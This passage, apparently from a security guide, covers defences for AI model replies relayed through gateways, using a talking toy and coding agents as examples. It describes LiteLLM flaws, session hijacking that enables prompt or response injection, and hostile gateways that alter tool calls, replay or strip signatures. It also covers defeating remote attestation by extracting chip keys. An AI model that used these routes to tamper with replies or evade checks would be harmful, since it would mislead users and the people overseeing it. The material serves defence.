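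The filter that checks a talking bear's sentences also has to run on the maker's own backend, after the reply comes back from the gateway. If the filter uses a model, its requests must not go through the gateway either. An allowlist is useful for the bear's actions, such as playing one of forty songs or changing the volume, because the maker can list them all, but nobody can list every permissible sentence. A filter will probably catch swearing, but a false answer about which berries are safe to eat may contain no suspicious words.

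### Flaws in gateways that companies run themselves

A company can run the gateway on its own servers, which removes the outside operator, but it then has to keep intruders out. LiteLLM illustrates the work involved. In 2026, the software had a series of access-control flaws, in addition to the three malicious releases of the package.

In June, Obsidian Security researchers showed that a person with an ordinary account could take over a LiteLLM gateway and rewrite the replies passing through it (*Breaking LiteLLM*). They had reported the flaws on 19 February. A first partial fix arrived within a week, but a public question from the researchers went unanswered for weeks. The release with all the fixes, 1.83.14-stable, came out on 25 April, 65 days after the report. The Hacker News (2026) notes that GitHub dates the release 2 May, which would make it 72 days. The Hacker News also describes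 the work as a demonstration, with no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

Updating to that version is no longer enough:

| Made public | What someone could do | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | An ordinary user could take over the gateway | 1.83.14-stable |
| September 2026 | Any logged-in user could obtain the company's provider keys | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2, among others |
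| October 2026 | Any user could gain an administrator's powers | 1.83.9 |
| December 2026 | Someone without an account could read files | 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 |

The September entry comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), and Palmer reported the October findings, which came from the security firm Check Point. The latest flaw, rated critical, appeared on 6 December in OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026). A company that last updated in June would still have the September and December flaws. One that installed version 1.107.0 in October would have the malicious release that Wang describes.

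Attackers have also used other flaws in LiteLLM. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added one to its list of flaws under active attack in June and another in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Attackers began using a database flaw less than 36 hours after its disclosure in April, so a three-day cooldown with no exemption for security fixes would have been too long. None of these reports mentions altered replies. An intruder with full control of the gateway could alter them, but a stolen provider key alone only lets an attacker run up the company's bill, not change the replies its customers get.

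Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. In February, the security firm Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from the setup guide (The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026)). In 191 of these, the owner had set no key, so any key would have worked. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) gives the same proportion. The scan did not cover gateways on companies' internal networks, which are harder to reach and probably more numerous. Wiz found more than 85,000 gateways in August but believes most of them are decoys or test systems, so nobody knows whether the proportion has fallen.

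LiteLLM's security policy does not treat a missing key as a vulnerability, since the operator made the mistake. That is defensible, but a gateway could prevent the mistake by refusing to start without a key. Until version 1.82.0-stable, LiteLLM instead started without one and gave everyone full administrator rights.

Check Point advises operators to remove unneeded accounts and to test whether limited accounts are actually limited. An assessor can test this by logging in with the weakest type of account and trying to change a setting. The Hacker News adds that the administration page doesn't show everything that runs on each request, so the operator should also compare the installed code and settings with a trusted copy.

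### A guessable session number

A server that handles many users at once has to match each reply to the right user. It usually does this with a session number that it gives each user at the start. A stranger who guesses the number can interfere with the session without controlling the server.

*JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), from the software security company JFrog, describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6515, in oatpp-mcp, a software library for the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way of connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. The library issued session numbers that were predictable and not unique, so an attacker who could reach the server could take over another user's session and have malicious responses returned to it. JFrog rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10 and listed no mitigation. According to GCVE (2025), a public list of vulnerabilities, CISA knew of no attacks when it assessed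 the flaw on 20 October 2025, but that was the day of publication, so the assessment is weak evidence about the months that followed.

Encrypting the connection wouldn't have helped, because the genuine server sent the bad response. The remedy is a long random session number. A random 128-bit number has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, so someone guessing a billion a second for a century would have roughly one chance in $10^{20}$ of hitting a particular one.

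The flaw's effect on the assistant depends on who or what receives the response. If the assistant's model reads the response and acts on planted instructions, the result is prompt injection. If the response goes straight to a person or a program, the result is response injection. Any gateway that keeps sessions for several customers could have the same flaw, so its operator should check how the software generates the numbers.

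### Choosing a route to the model

| Route | What speaks for it | Who could change a reply between the provider and the company |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Fewest parties, no extra software to update | Nobody, if TLS works correctly |
| Gateway the company runs itself | One connection, own logs, spending limits, no outside operator | Anyone who gains control of the gateway |
| Hosted gateway from a known company | Many models, no server to maintain, a contract | The operator's staff, intruders, and any gateways behind it |
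| Unknown reseller | Low price, access where the provider offers none | The reseller and any number of unseen others |

A product that uses one model has little reason to put a gateway between the application and the model. To keep the assistant working when a provider fails, a company can write direct connections to two providers and switch between them. If each provider were unavailable 0.5% of the time, a bear with one provider would be silent for about 44 hours a year. With two providers whose failures were independent, it would be silent for about 13 minutes. The company would need a second contract and a second set of tests, because the bear's character may come across differently on another model.

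Running its own gateway makes sense for a company that has many applications and someone responsible for keeping the gateway updated. Without that person, a hosted gateway may well be safer, since an operator with thousands of customers can respond to a new flaw at any hour. The evidence doesn't settle this, because nobody has tested the large hosted gateways the way Liu's team tested the small ones. A customer has to rely on the operator's reputation and the contract, which should specify which other gateways the operator uses and whether it ever edits replies. Some large services, such as Amazon Bedrock, run many of the models themselves, so for those models the same company forwards the request and answers it.

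Resellers can save customers money, and for some people they are the only way to reach a model. Someone who uses one to summarise public articles risks little more than a bad summary, but for a child's toy or an agent that runs commands, the saving isn't worth the risk. Obsidian Security advises against unknown resellers altogether, and such resellers may also supply a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Crosley suggests that trust needs some outside basis, such as a known team, a contract or a legal system in which the customer could enforce one. Marketplace reviews don't count, because the customers who write them can't see an altered tool call either. A programmer who has to use a reseller should approve each action by hand, keep passwords out of everything the agent reads and run the agent in a sandbox.

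Switching routes usually means editing one address in a settings file, as FoloToy's owners can do, so companies sometimes start using a gateway without anyone having decided to. The backend can prevent this by sending requests only to addresses on a short list. Changes to that list should need a second person's approval, like changes to the assistant's instructions.

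## Signing replies so that changes can be detected

Allowlists and reviewing models check whether a reply looks acceptable, but a gateway can send a harmful reply that passes these checks. If the model provider signs its replies, the application can instead check whether a reply is what the provider sent, which is easier.

Digital signatures are an old technology, but deciding what to sign is hard because legitimate gateways and filters also change replies. People soon switch off a check that keeps rejecting legitimate replies.

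### How AEX signs a reply

AEX (Attestation Extension), a proposal Guan published in March 2026, adds a field to the messages that applications and model providers already exchange in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. Suppose a talking bear's backend asks a model, through a gateway, whether the red berries in the garden are safe to eat. The model answers, "No, ask a grown-up first."

1. The backend adds a field to its request that asks for a signature, and it keeps a copy of the request.
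2. The provider puts the request that reached it into a standard form and hashes it.
3. It does the same with the model's reply.
4. It signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the reply, along with its own name and the name of the key.
5. The backend takes the signature off and hashes its own copy of the request and the reply that arrived. It accepts the reply only if both hashes match the signed ones and the signature is valid for a provider it trusts.

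In symbols, for a request $R$ and a reply $O$,

$$h_R=H(\text{request label}\,\|\,J(R)),\qquad h_O=H(\text{reply label}\,\|\,J(O)),\qquad s=\mathrm{Sign}(sk,(h_R,h_O,\dots)),$$

where $H$ is SHA-256, $J$ puts a message into standard form, $\|$ joins two texts, and $sk$ is the provider's secret key. The labels stop anyone from passing off the hash of a request as the hash of a reply.

Programs need the standard form because they can write the same JSON in different ways. One program might write "stars: 5, moon: 1.0" and another "moon: 1, stars: 5", which contain the same information but would have different hashes. AEX uses an existing standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the number format. A gateway can therefore change the layout without breaking the signature, but if it changes "No" to "Yes", the hashes no longer match.

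Signing only the reply would leave a large gap, because anyone with an account can get a model to repeat almost any sentence, and the provider would sign it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, calls this a signing oracle attack. Because AEX also signs the question's hash, a gateway can't present that sentence as the answer to the child's question. The backend will also notice if the gateway added instructions to the question.

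Some additions to a request are harmless, such as a tracking number, so AEX lets the application choose whether the signature covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. If the application lists the fields to cover, the signature also records which of them were missing. For example, if the bear's backend lists the tools field but leaves it out of the request, and a gateway then adds a tool, the hashes won't match.

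### Old replies and missing signatures

A gateway could save a signed reply and deliver it later, which security engineers call a replay. Suppose a child asks the bear every morning whether it will rain, and on Tuesday the provider signs the reply "No". The gateway could deliver that reply on Thursday, when it is raining. The signature would still be valid because the question, and so its hash, is the same.

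The remedy is a nonce, a random number that the backend puts into each request and the provider includes in $h_R$. Thursday's request has a new nonce, so Tuesday's signature doesn't match it. The backend has to check that the reply matches the nonce it just sent, not merely that there is a nonce. Guan recommends nonces but leaves them optional so that existing applications can adopt AEX more easily. A toy maker has no old applications to support and should always use a nonce.

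Nonces also help a little with privacy, because without them anyone who sees the signed records can tell when two children have asked the same question. But AEX returns the nonce with the signature, so someone who obtains a record can still hash likely questions with that nonce until one matches. A maker should guard these records as carefully as transcripts.

The simplest attack on a signature is to delete it. AEX lets the application mark the signature as required, and a provider that can't sign must then return an error instead of an unsigned reply. This works well with an honest service that doesn't support AEX, but it isn't enough against a hostile gateway, because the "required" flag passes through the gateway and the signature doesn't cover it. The gateway can remove the whole field, collect an ordinary unsigned reply and pass it on. The backend must therefore record that it asked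 for a signature and reject any reply without one.

Luo and colleagues built this rule into sign-c, their signing scheme for protecting agents' tool calls. A small program on the user's computer is configured in advance with the providers that sign and their keys. It rejects the reply if a gateway removes or forges the signature, claims that the provider doesn't sign, or sends the request to a different model. The gateway can still withhold the reply, but the user will notice.

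### Replies that arrive in pieces

Most assistants send a reply in pieces while the model is still writing it. If the provider signed each piece separately, every signature could be valid even though the gateway had dropped a piece or swapped two of them. AEX instead links the pieces in a hash chain. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and each new value depends on the one before it:

$$c_0=H(\text{stream label}\,\|\,h_R\,\|\,h_E),\qquad c_i=H\bigl(c_{i-1}\,\|\,H(\text{piece label}\,\|\,i\,\|\,J(C_i))\bigr).$$

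Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th piece, and $h_E$ is the hash of the request after any permitted changes, so it equals $h_R$ if there were none. The provider signs the last value. The application computes the same chain from the pieces that arrive and compares the results.

A small stand-in rule shows how this works without a computer. Take

$$\text{new}=(3\times\text{old}+\text{piece})\bmod 101,$$

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. Start at 7 and send the pieces 5, 9 and 4. The first step gives $3\times7+5=26$, the second $3\times26+9=87$, and the third $3\times87+4=265$, which leaves 63. The provider signs 63.

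| What arrives | Chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 4, as sent | 7 → 26 → 87 → 63 | 63, accepted |
| 5, 4, with the second piece missing | 7 → 26 → 82 | 82, rejected |
| 5, 4, 9, with the last two swapped | 7 → 26 → 82 → 53 | 53, rejected |
| 5, 10, 1, a forgery | 7 → 26 → 88 → 63 | 63, wrongly accepted |

In the last row, the forger changed the second piece and then chose a third piece that brings the result back to 63. Anyone can do this with pencil and paper, so the real scheme uses SHA-256. The only known way to find a matching forgery for SHA-256 is trial and error, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

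The starting value ties the pieces to the question. If it is 8 instead of 7, the genuine pieces give 90, so a gateway can't reuse them to answer a different question.

The signature on the whole reply arrives with the last piece, when the user may already have read or heard the rest. A gateway can also do harm by cutting a reply short. "You can eat them" is dangerous if the missing piece was "once a grown-up has checked". AEX therefore allows checkpoints, which are signatures on the chain partway through. Verifying a checkpoint shows that everything up to that point is genuine, and if the final signature never comes, the reply is incomplete. Guan recommends that verifiers distinguish eight outcomes, including an altered reply, a reply that stopped after a verified part, and a key that the verifier couldn't obtain. An agent should wait for the final signature before it runs any tool call.

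### Receipts for permitted changes

A toy maker may want its filter to change some replies. The provider's signature would then no longer match the text that reaches the toy, and a strict check would reject replies changed by the filter as well as those changed by an attacker.

AEX solves this with signed receipts. Suppose the provider signs a reply that contains a swear word and has hash $h_0$, and the filter replaces the whole reply with "Let's talk about something else", which has hash $h_1$. The filter signs a receipt that records the change from $h_0$ to $h_1$ and the policy it applied. The backend's final signature includes the provider's signed statement about $h_0$ and the filter's receipt. The toy checks that the chain of hashes starts with one signed by a provider it trusts, passes only through services it trusts, and ends at the hash of the reply it received. If a second service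 changes the reply again, it adds another receipt. A service that rewrites requests can sign receipts in the same way.

The toy receives only a hash of the original reply, so it can't check whether the change was sensible. Someone who steals the filter's key can write a valid receipt for replacing any reply with any other. To limit the damage, a maker can add a rule, which isn't in AEX, that the filter may substitute only approved stock sentences. The toy can then store those sentences and reject any changed reply that isn't one of them.

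Receipts and checkpoints don't work together. A checkpoint covers part of the provider's original text, which the toy no longer receives once a filter has rewritten the reply. Guan's current version therefore lets the toy check a filtered reply only when it is complete, so the child waits longer for the first word.

### Finding and replacing the keys

A verifier needs to get the provider's public key from somewhere the gateway can't interfere with. If the key came with the reply, a gateway could alter the reply, sign it with its own key and enclose that key instead. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft for an internet standard, likewise notes that a key inside a receipt shows that nobody has altered the receipt, but not who issued it.

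Under AEX, each issuer publishes its keys at a fixed address on its website, and the verifier fetches them over TLS. A hostile gateway can publish keys on its own website too, so the verifier also needs a list of the issuers it trusts. If all the user's internet traffic has to pass through the gateway, Luo and colleagues put the key inside the checking program instead. A toy can receive the key in a signed firmware update.

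Providers should replace signing keys regularly, since a key in use all day on many servers is easier to steal than one in a safe. Sharif proposes three levels of keys. A root key lasts for years and signs keys that last for months, which in turn sign the keys used for individual replies. The provider replaces these reply keys at least monthly and keeps each old public key online for another 30 days. If a provider replaced a key on 1 April, a reply it had signed on 31 March could still be checked until 1 May. A parent who complains in June about something the bear said in March would need the provider's archive to check the reply, so the maker should save the public key with each stored reply.

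In Sharif's design, if someone steals a key, the provider removes it from the website and publishes a signed cancellation. Verifiers usually save keys to avoid fetching them for every reply, so a verifier that saves them for a day may accept the thief's signatures for up to a day. If verifiers fetched keys every time, an attacker could send replies that name nonexistent keys and make the verifier flood the provider's website with requests. Guan advises limiting how often the verifier fetches keys again.

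### What the check costs

Guan built a prototype on one computer, with a simulated model, two proxies that rewrote requests, and a gateway that checked the signatures. After three warm-up runs, he recorded 20 runs in each of five situations, and all 100 replies passed.

| Situation | Median time to check |
|---|---|
| Complete reply | 0.495 ms |
| Complete reply with a receipt for a changed reply | 0.710 ms |
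| Reply in pieces, with a checkpoint | 0.843 ms |
| Complete reply with two receipts for changed requests | 0.952 ms |
| Reply in pieces, with a receipt for a changed reply | 1.491 ms |

A model usually takes a second or more to answer, so nobody would notice an extra 1.5 milliseconds. The test didn't measure how long the check would take on a toy's small chip, or over the internet if the verifier has to fetch a key first. It also didn't measure what signing would cost a provider with hundreds of millions of users, though Luo and colleagues found that sign-c added only 0.0167% to the delay, or about 1.7 milliseconds on a ten-second reply.

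AEX has two limits that matter more than speed. It covers only JSON messages, and Guan leaves audio for later work, so it does not protect speech played through a loudspeaker. And if an intruder gets control of an issuer, the issuer signs the intruder's words and the check passes, as happened when LiteLLM's release pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026.

### Other ways to sign a reply

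HTTP Message Signatures, the internet standard by Backman and colleagues, lets a sender choose which parts of a web message to sign, so the sender can leave out anything that intermediaries normally change. The sender can also link a response to its request. AEX borrows this approach. The standard covers a message's body by signing a hash of its exact bytes, so a gateway breaks the signature even if it only reorders the fields in the body. The standard also has no rules for a reply that arrives in pieces.

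Sharif's draft, dated 31 March 2026, tries to prove more than AEX does. Besides the hashes of the request and the reply, the provider signs the model's version, a hash of its files, the time, a nonce and a running number. Verifiers should reject a reply that is more than 300 seconds old or has a nonce they have seen before. If a reply is sent in pieces, the provider sends one signature at the end. The draft lapsed on 2 October 2026, as internet drafts do after six months unless renewed. A newer draft, Tsyrulnikov's *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (2026), combines similar hashes with evidence about the hardware.

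EigenAI, a service that runs open models, already signs its replies. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, each signature covers the network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, and customers can look up the signer in a public record on the Ethereum blockchain. The signature includes no nonce or timestamp, so someone could pass off an old reply to the same question as new. It covers only the text of a reply, not its tool calls. EigenLabs also joins the four parts without separators, so someone could move text between the end of the prompt and the start of the reply without invalidating the signature. Signing the length of each part as well would prevent this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a further safeguard, which is to make the model give identical output for identical input so that others can check a reply by repeating the run.

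The software package *llm_sign* works with vLLM, a program for running open models on your own servers. It signs the request and the reply with the secret key of the server's ordinary web certificate, and the client checks the certificate much as a browser would. The operator needs no new keys, but an intruder who steals the certificate's key can impersonate the website as well as the model. The client must also check the name on the certificate, since a gateway can easily get a valid certificate for its own address. For now, vLLM signs only complete chat replies, and only if the operator turns signing on.

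Sign-c deliberately covers much less of the reply than AEX. It signs the tool calls, the reason the model stopped and the request, but not the text. Luo's team argues that signing the whole reply fails in practice because honest gateways reformat replies and join pieces together. AEX's standard form allows for reordered fields and different spacing, but joining pieces counts as a change that needs a receipt, which today's gateways don't issue. With sign-c, the checking program rejected every altered reply and no honest ones. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, the hostile gateway's success rate fell from 74.6% to zero.

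For a coding agent, sign-c looks like the better choice, because the damage comes from the commands. It would do almost nothing for a talking bear, because it leaves the bear's words unsigned.

| Scheme | What the signature covers | Protection against old replies | Replies in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | Request and whole reply | Optional nonce | Hash chain with checkpoints |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Whichever parts the sender chooses | Optional nonce | No rules for them |
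| Sharif's draft | Request, reply, model version and files, time | Nonce and a 300-second limit | One signature at the end |
| EigenAI | Model name, prompt and text of the reply | None if the question is the same | Not described |
| llm_sign | Request and reply, including the model's name | Not described | Not covered |
| Sign-c | Request, tool calls and reason for stopping | Session and turn numbers | Checked once reassembled |

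### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign today

All three companies attach an unreadable block of data to some replies, and two of them call it a signature, but customers cannot use any of these blocks to check a reply.

*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, describes the "signature" field on Claude's thinking blocks, which contain the model's reasoning before it answers. The field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The application sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server uses it to check that Claude produced the reasoning. Customers have no key to check it with, and Anthropic tells them not to interpret it. In the documentation's examples, the answer and the tool calls have no signature.

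The cryptographer Matthew Green tested these fields and concluded in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that Anthropic's appears to contain no real signature. It seems to use authenticated encryption, which hides data and lets only someone with the secret key detect changes. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning looked much the same to him. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents the encrypted content as a convenience for customers who don't store conversations on OpenAI's servers.

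Google calls its version a "thought signature". According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini 3 models attach one to the first tool call in each step, and the customer has to return it or get an error. Plain text may have one too, but returning it is optional. Google also documents a dummy value that developers can use to skip the check, for example when they move a conversation from another company's model. This bypass is reasonable for a feature that helps the model remember its reasoning, but it would be odd in a defence against tampering. Google Cloud's *thought signatures* adds that the signatures never expire.

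Anthropic recently made its check stricter. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the server now tests whether a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The stricter check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 using four other models. It is meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's reasoning without permission.

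This check usually wouldn't catch a hostile gateway, because it covers the messages that came before the reasoning, and the answer comes after it. If a gateway changes the answer, the customer sends back the changed version, and Claude's next piece of reasoning builds on it.

The large providers already detect changes to the part of the reply they want to protect, for their own use. Customers get no equivalent way to detect changes to the reply's words and commands.

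### Why large providers don't sign every reply

The blogger meawoppl wrote in March 2026 that no major lab signed its outputs, and that adding a signature would be "an afternoon of engineering work". He thinks the obstacle is money, because a signed reply is worth something to people who didn't buy it. Someone could pay a few cents for a signed analysis of a contract and pass it to a hundred others, who could all verify, without paying the provider, that the model wrote it.

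This is a guess about motives, and the resale market may be smaller than he fears. People can already pass on the text, and most readers want the answer more than proof of its origin. A provider could also avoid the problem by using a message authentication code instead of a signature. The provider and the customer would agree on a secret key $k$, and the provider would send

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}(k,(h_R,h_O))$$

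with each reply. The customer could detect any change, but couldn't prove anything to a third party, because anyone who knows $k$ can compute $t$ themselves. Resale is therefore an argument against publicly verifiable signatures, not against detecting tampering. The two sides would have to agree on $k$ without the gateway learning it, for instance over one direct connection.

Providers have other reasons to hesitate. If the model gives bad advice, the signature is lasting evidence that it did. meawoppl counts this accountability as a benefit, but a company's lawyers may not. Customers might dislike signatures too, since they would prove that a leaked conversation was real. People might also mistake a signature for an endorsement, when it would show only that the model produced the words, perhaps because somebody asked it to repeat them.

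If honest gateways break signatures by reformatting replies, the provider will get complaints about false alarms. Guan's proposal still lacks a public library for checking signatures and a shared set of test cases for programmers using different languages. The "afternoon" probably covers only the signature itself, not the keys, documentation or years of support.

Signing mostly benefits customers who use gateways, since a customer with a direct connection already has TLS. A provider may see little reason to protect people who use gateways to pay less or to get round regional restrictions.

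Still, providers would benefit from signing replies. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and 45.83% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of the model's identity. Bad answers from a substitute model harm the reputation of the company whose name is on it. With signatures, a buyer could tell that a reply didn't come from that company. When a coding agent deletes someone's files, a signed tool call would also show whether the model issued the command.

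Tool calls are probably the best place to start signing. They are short and structured, hardly anyone would want to resell them, and a program can check them without human help. Luo's team suggests that a provider could put the signature in one extra line of the response that existing software would ignore. The case for signing ordinary chat is weaker, and a message authentication code would probably be enough for most customers.

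### Where to check the signature

A check protects only against changes made before it, so it belongs as close as possible to the point where someone hears the reply or a program acts on it, and after the reply has passed through every party that the product's owner doesn't trust.

In a coding agent, the signature should be checked on the user's own computer, just before a tool call runs. Sign-c's checking program runs there, between the agent and the internet, so it works without changes to the agent. Checking at a company's central server would leave replies unprotected between the server and the programmer's laptop. Some agents run code they find in the text of a reply, so for these the signature has to cover the text as well. Otherwise, the agent could run unsigned code even though the check passed.

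In an app, the company's backend usually changes the reply before it reaches the phone. The backend should check the provider's signature, apply its filter, and sign the result, and the app should check the backend's signature before it shows anything. An installed app can do this check more safely than a web page can. The page's code comes from the company's server each time, so an intruder on that server can send a page that skips the check.

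A talking toy's replies are harder to protect because the text is converted to speech. If the maker trusts its text-to-speech service less than its own backend, it can run the speech software on its own servers or inside the toy. If it uses the service anyway, there is no way to show that the sound matches the signed text. The program that produces the final sound should sign it, and the toy should check that signature with a public key from its firmware before playing the sound.

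A toy's backend can link the sound in a hash chain and sign it once a second. This delays the first word by about a second, whereas a single signature at the end of a 20-second reply would make the child wait for the whole reply. An Ed25519 signature, the type AEX uses, takes 64 bytes, so signing once a second adds about 3% to speech compressed to 16 kilobits (2,000 bytes) per second.

The program that signs the sound needs its own protection, because whoever controls it can decide what the bear says. It should run on a separate machine and accept only text that has a valid provider signature or is an approved stock sentence. An intruder on the rest of the backend could then silence the bear, but couldn't make it say words of their own.

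Makers can't apply that rule today to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies don't sign the text. For now, the signing machine should fetch the reply directly from the provider over TLS. The rest of the design already works. Signing the audio would protect a toy from someone who swaps the files in the maker's storage, and it would stop a phone app from altering replies as it relays them to the toy.

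When a check fails, the toy should say a sentence stored in its own firmware, such as "I can't answer that right now", because a child may take silence for a flat battery. The toy should then report the failure to the maker. A single failure may be due to a bad connection, but a hundred on the same evening probably have another cause.

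## Checking where a reply came from

A signature identifies the company that signed a reply, but not the model that wrote it or the software on the machine that held the key.

Other evidence can help show where a reply came from. Some processors can report which software a computer is running, and customers can test whether the answers they get resemble those of the model they paid for. Companies can also label text or sound as AI-generated, but people can easily mistake these labels for protection against tampering.

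### A signed report from the hardware

In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a report on the software the computer is running. AMD, Intel and Nvidia make chips that can run a program in a sealed-off part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware stops everything outside, including the machine's administrators, from reading or changing the program's memory. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of it, called the measurement.

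Suppose a phone wants to talk to an assistant that runs this way.

1. The phone sends a fresh random number $n$.
2. The program makes a new key pair. It keeps the secret key inside the sealed area and hands the public key $B$ to the chip.
3. The chip signs the measurement $m$, the version $v$ of its own firmware, and a hash of $B$ and $n$.
4. The phone checks the report.
5. The phone uses $B$ to set up an encrypted connection that only that program can take part in.

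In simplified form, the chip's signature is

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{chip}},\,(m,\,v,\,H(B\,\|\,n))).$$

The phone accepts the report only if the manufacturer has certified the chip's key, $m$ is on a list of approved software, $v$ is recent enough, and $n$ is the number the phone just sent. Including $B$ ties the report to the connection. Without $B$, an intruder could fetch a genuine report from a machine running approved software, pass it to the phone, and then answer from a different machine.

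The reply now travels from the sealed program to the phone over what is effectively one encrypted connection, and the company's own staff and servers are outside it.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a deployed service of this kind, which summarises unread messages and suggests wording for new ones. Since May it has also powered Incognito Chat, a mode of Meta's assistant whose conversations Meta says it can't see, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Meta built the system for privacy, but the same design protects the replies from tampering.

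The service runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. The sealed program checks a signed report from the graphics chip before using the chip, and shuts down if anything doesn't match. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and lists the oldest firmware versions it will accept.

The app also needs a list of approved software. If Meta alone controlled that list, an intruder at Meta could add their own program to it. Meta therefore submits the hash of every program, model and system prompt to a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, which signs each entry. The app refuses software without a signed entry. Approvals expire after weeks for the operating system and months for the models, and Meta publishes a list of cancelled software every three hours. None of this prevents a bad release, but it leaves a record that outsiders can inspect.

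Researchers can examine the programs, but the models and system prompts stay private, and the log contains only their hashes. If somebody edited a system prompt, as happened with Grok's, outsiders could tell that it had changed but not what it now contained.

A log is also useful only if it is in use. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of this log in May 2026 and found that 30 had never moved beyond their starting state and 10 had not been set up. TechRepublic adds that this does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats. Some of the sections may have been spare. Still, Meta describes weekly releases of its base software, so a log in regular use should have had more in it.

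### What attestation leaves open

An intruder in the backend can still feed the sealed program bad material, such as a doctored document, and the model will then write the bad reply itself. An intruder's release also gets a log entry and a valid report if it goes through the normal process, however the intruder got it approved. LiteLLM's October release had a genuine signature for much the same reason.

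The protection ends where the encrypted connection ends. If a toy maker uses an attested model but receives the replies on its own ordinary server, checking the report rules out tampering by a hostile gateway but not by an intruder on that server. To protect the whole route, the maker would also have to run the filter and the speech software in sealed environments, and the toy itself would have to check the report.

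The measurement may also leave out the model, because the program loads the model's very large files after it starts. Tinfoil, a company that runs models on protected hardware, describes one solution in its documentation, *Attestation architecture*. It puts a hash of the model's files into the published configuration, and the sealed program refuses files that don't match. Customers can check this hash against the public files if the model is open. If the model is closed, they can only tell whether it has changed.

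Auditors and researchers have found many faults in these systems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In two cases, the sealed program read outside information that the chip had not measured, so an insider could have bypassed the protection while the report stayed valid. In another, the app accepted the firmware's self-reported version number, which could have let old, flawed firmware pass as new. Because the report also lacked a random number from the phone, someone who had broken into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely.

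Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why in writing. Trail of Bits considers the issues implementation mistakes and expects other services to repeat them. That seems likely, since few companies can pay for as much outside review as Meta did.

Weaknesses in the chips are harder to deal with. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the WhatsApp service and warned that its guarantees rest mainly on AMD and Nvidia features that are fairly new and have an imperfect record. Researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech then showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign the reports (SecurityWeek). With those keys, an attacker can run AI software with no protection and still pass the check. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of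 these processors using software alone.

A thief with one chip's key can imitate an approved server from any computer. The app can limit this by accepting only particular chips. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the log, so a key taken from a second-hand server shouldn't work.

The protection slows a model modestly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, timed a small open model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection cut output from 971 tokens a second to 943, or just under 3%. With a single request, it cut output speed by about 15%, and the first token arrived after 71 milliseconds instead of 65. Large models need several graphics chips, and Meta notes that the links between them are unencrypted on the generation it uses. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts those links, according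 to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Most of the expense is upkeep. The provider has to publish its software in a form that outsiders can rebuild and compare, which Meta had not fully done at the time of the audit, and respond each time somebody breaks a chip's security.

### Testing whether the expected model is answering

Attestation needs the provider's cooperation. Customers who don't get it can still ask questions and study the answers, and this matters most with resellers.

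The largest test so far is the audit that Guan cites, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The team searched the code accompanying papers from two research conferences for unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

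The team identified the models with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. The team tested eight models at each of three services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed, which is the 45.83% that Guan quotes. The team chose the three services for their popularity and coverage, and doesn't extend the figure to the other 14 services.

One service's "GPT-4o-mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two of the three services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but apparently supplied the version that doesn't reason. One of those two also seems to have given customers who asked for Gemini 2.0 Flash the newer 2.5 Flash, at about seven times the official price. The third service seems to have made the same switch.

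The team also tested its methods on six services of its own, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a dishonest one 5% of the time. If all 24 endpoints had been honest, the expected number of failures would be about $24\times0.03\approx0.7$, so chance can't explain the 11 failures unless the error rates are far higher outside the test.

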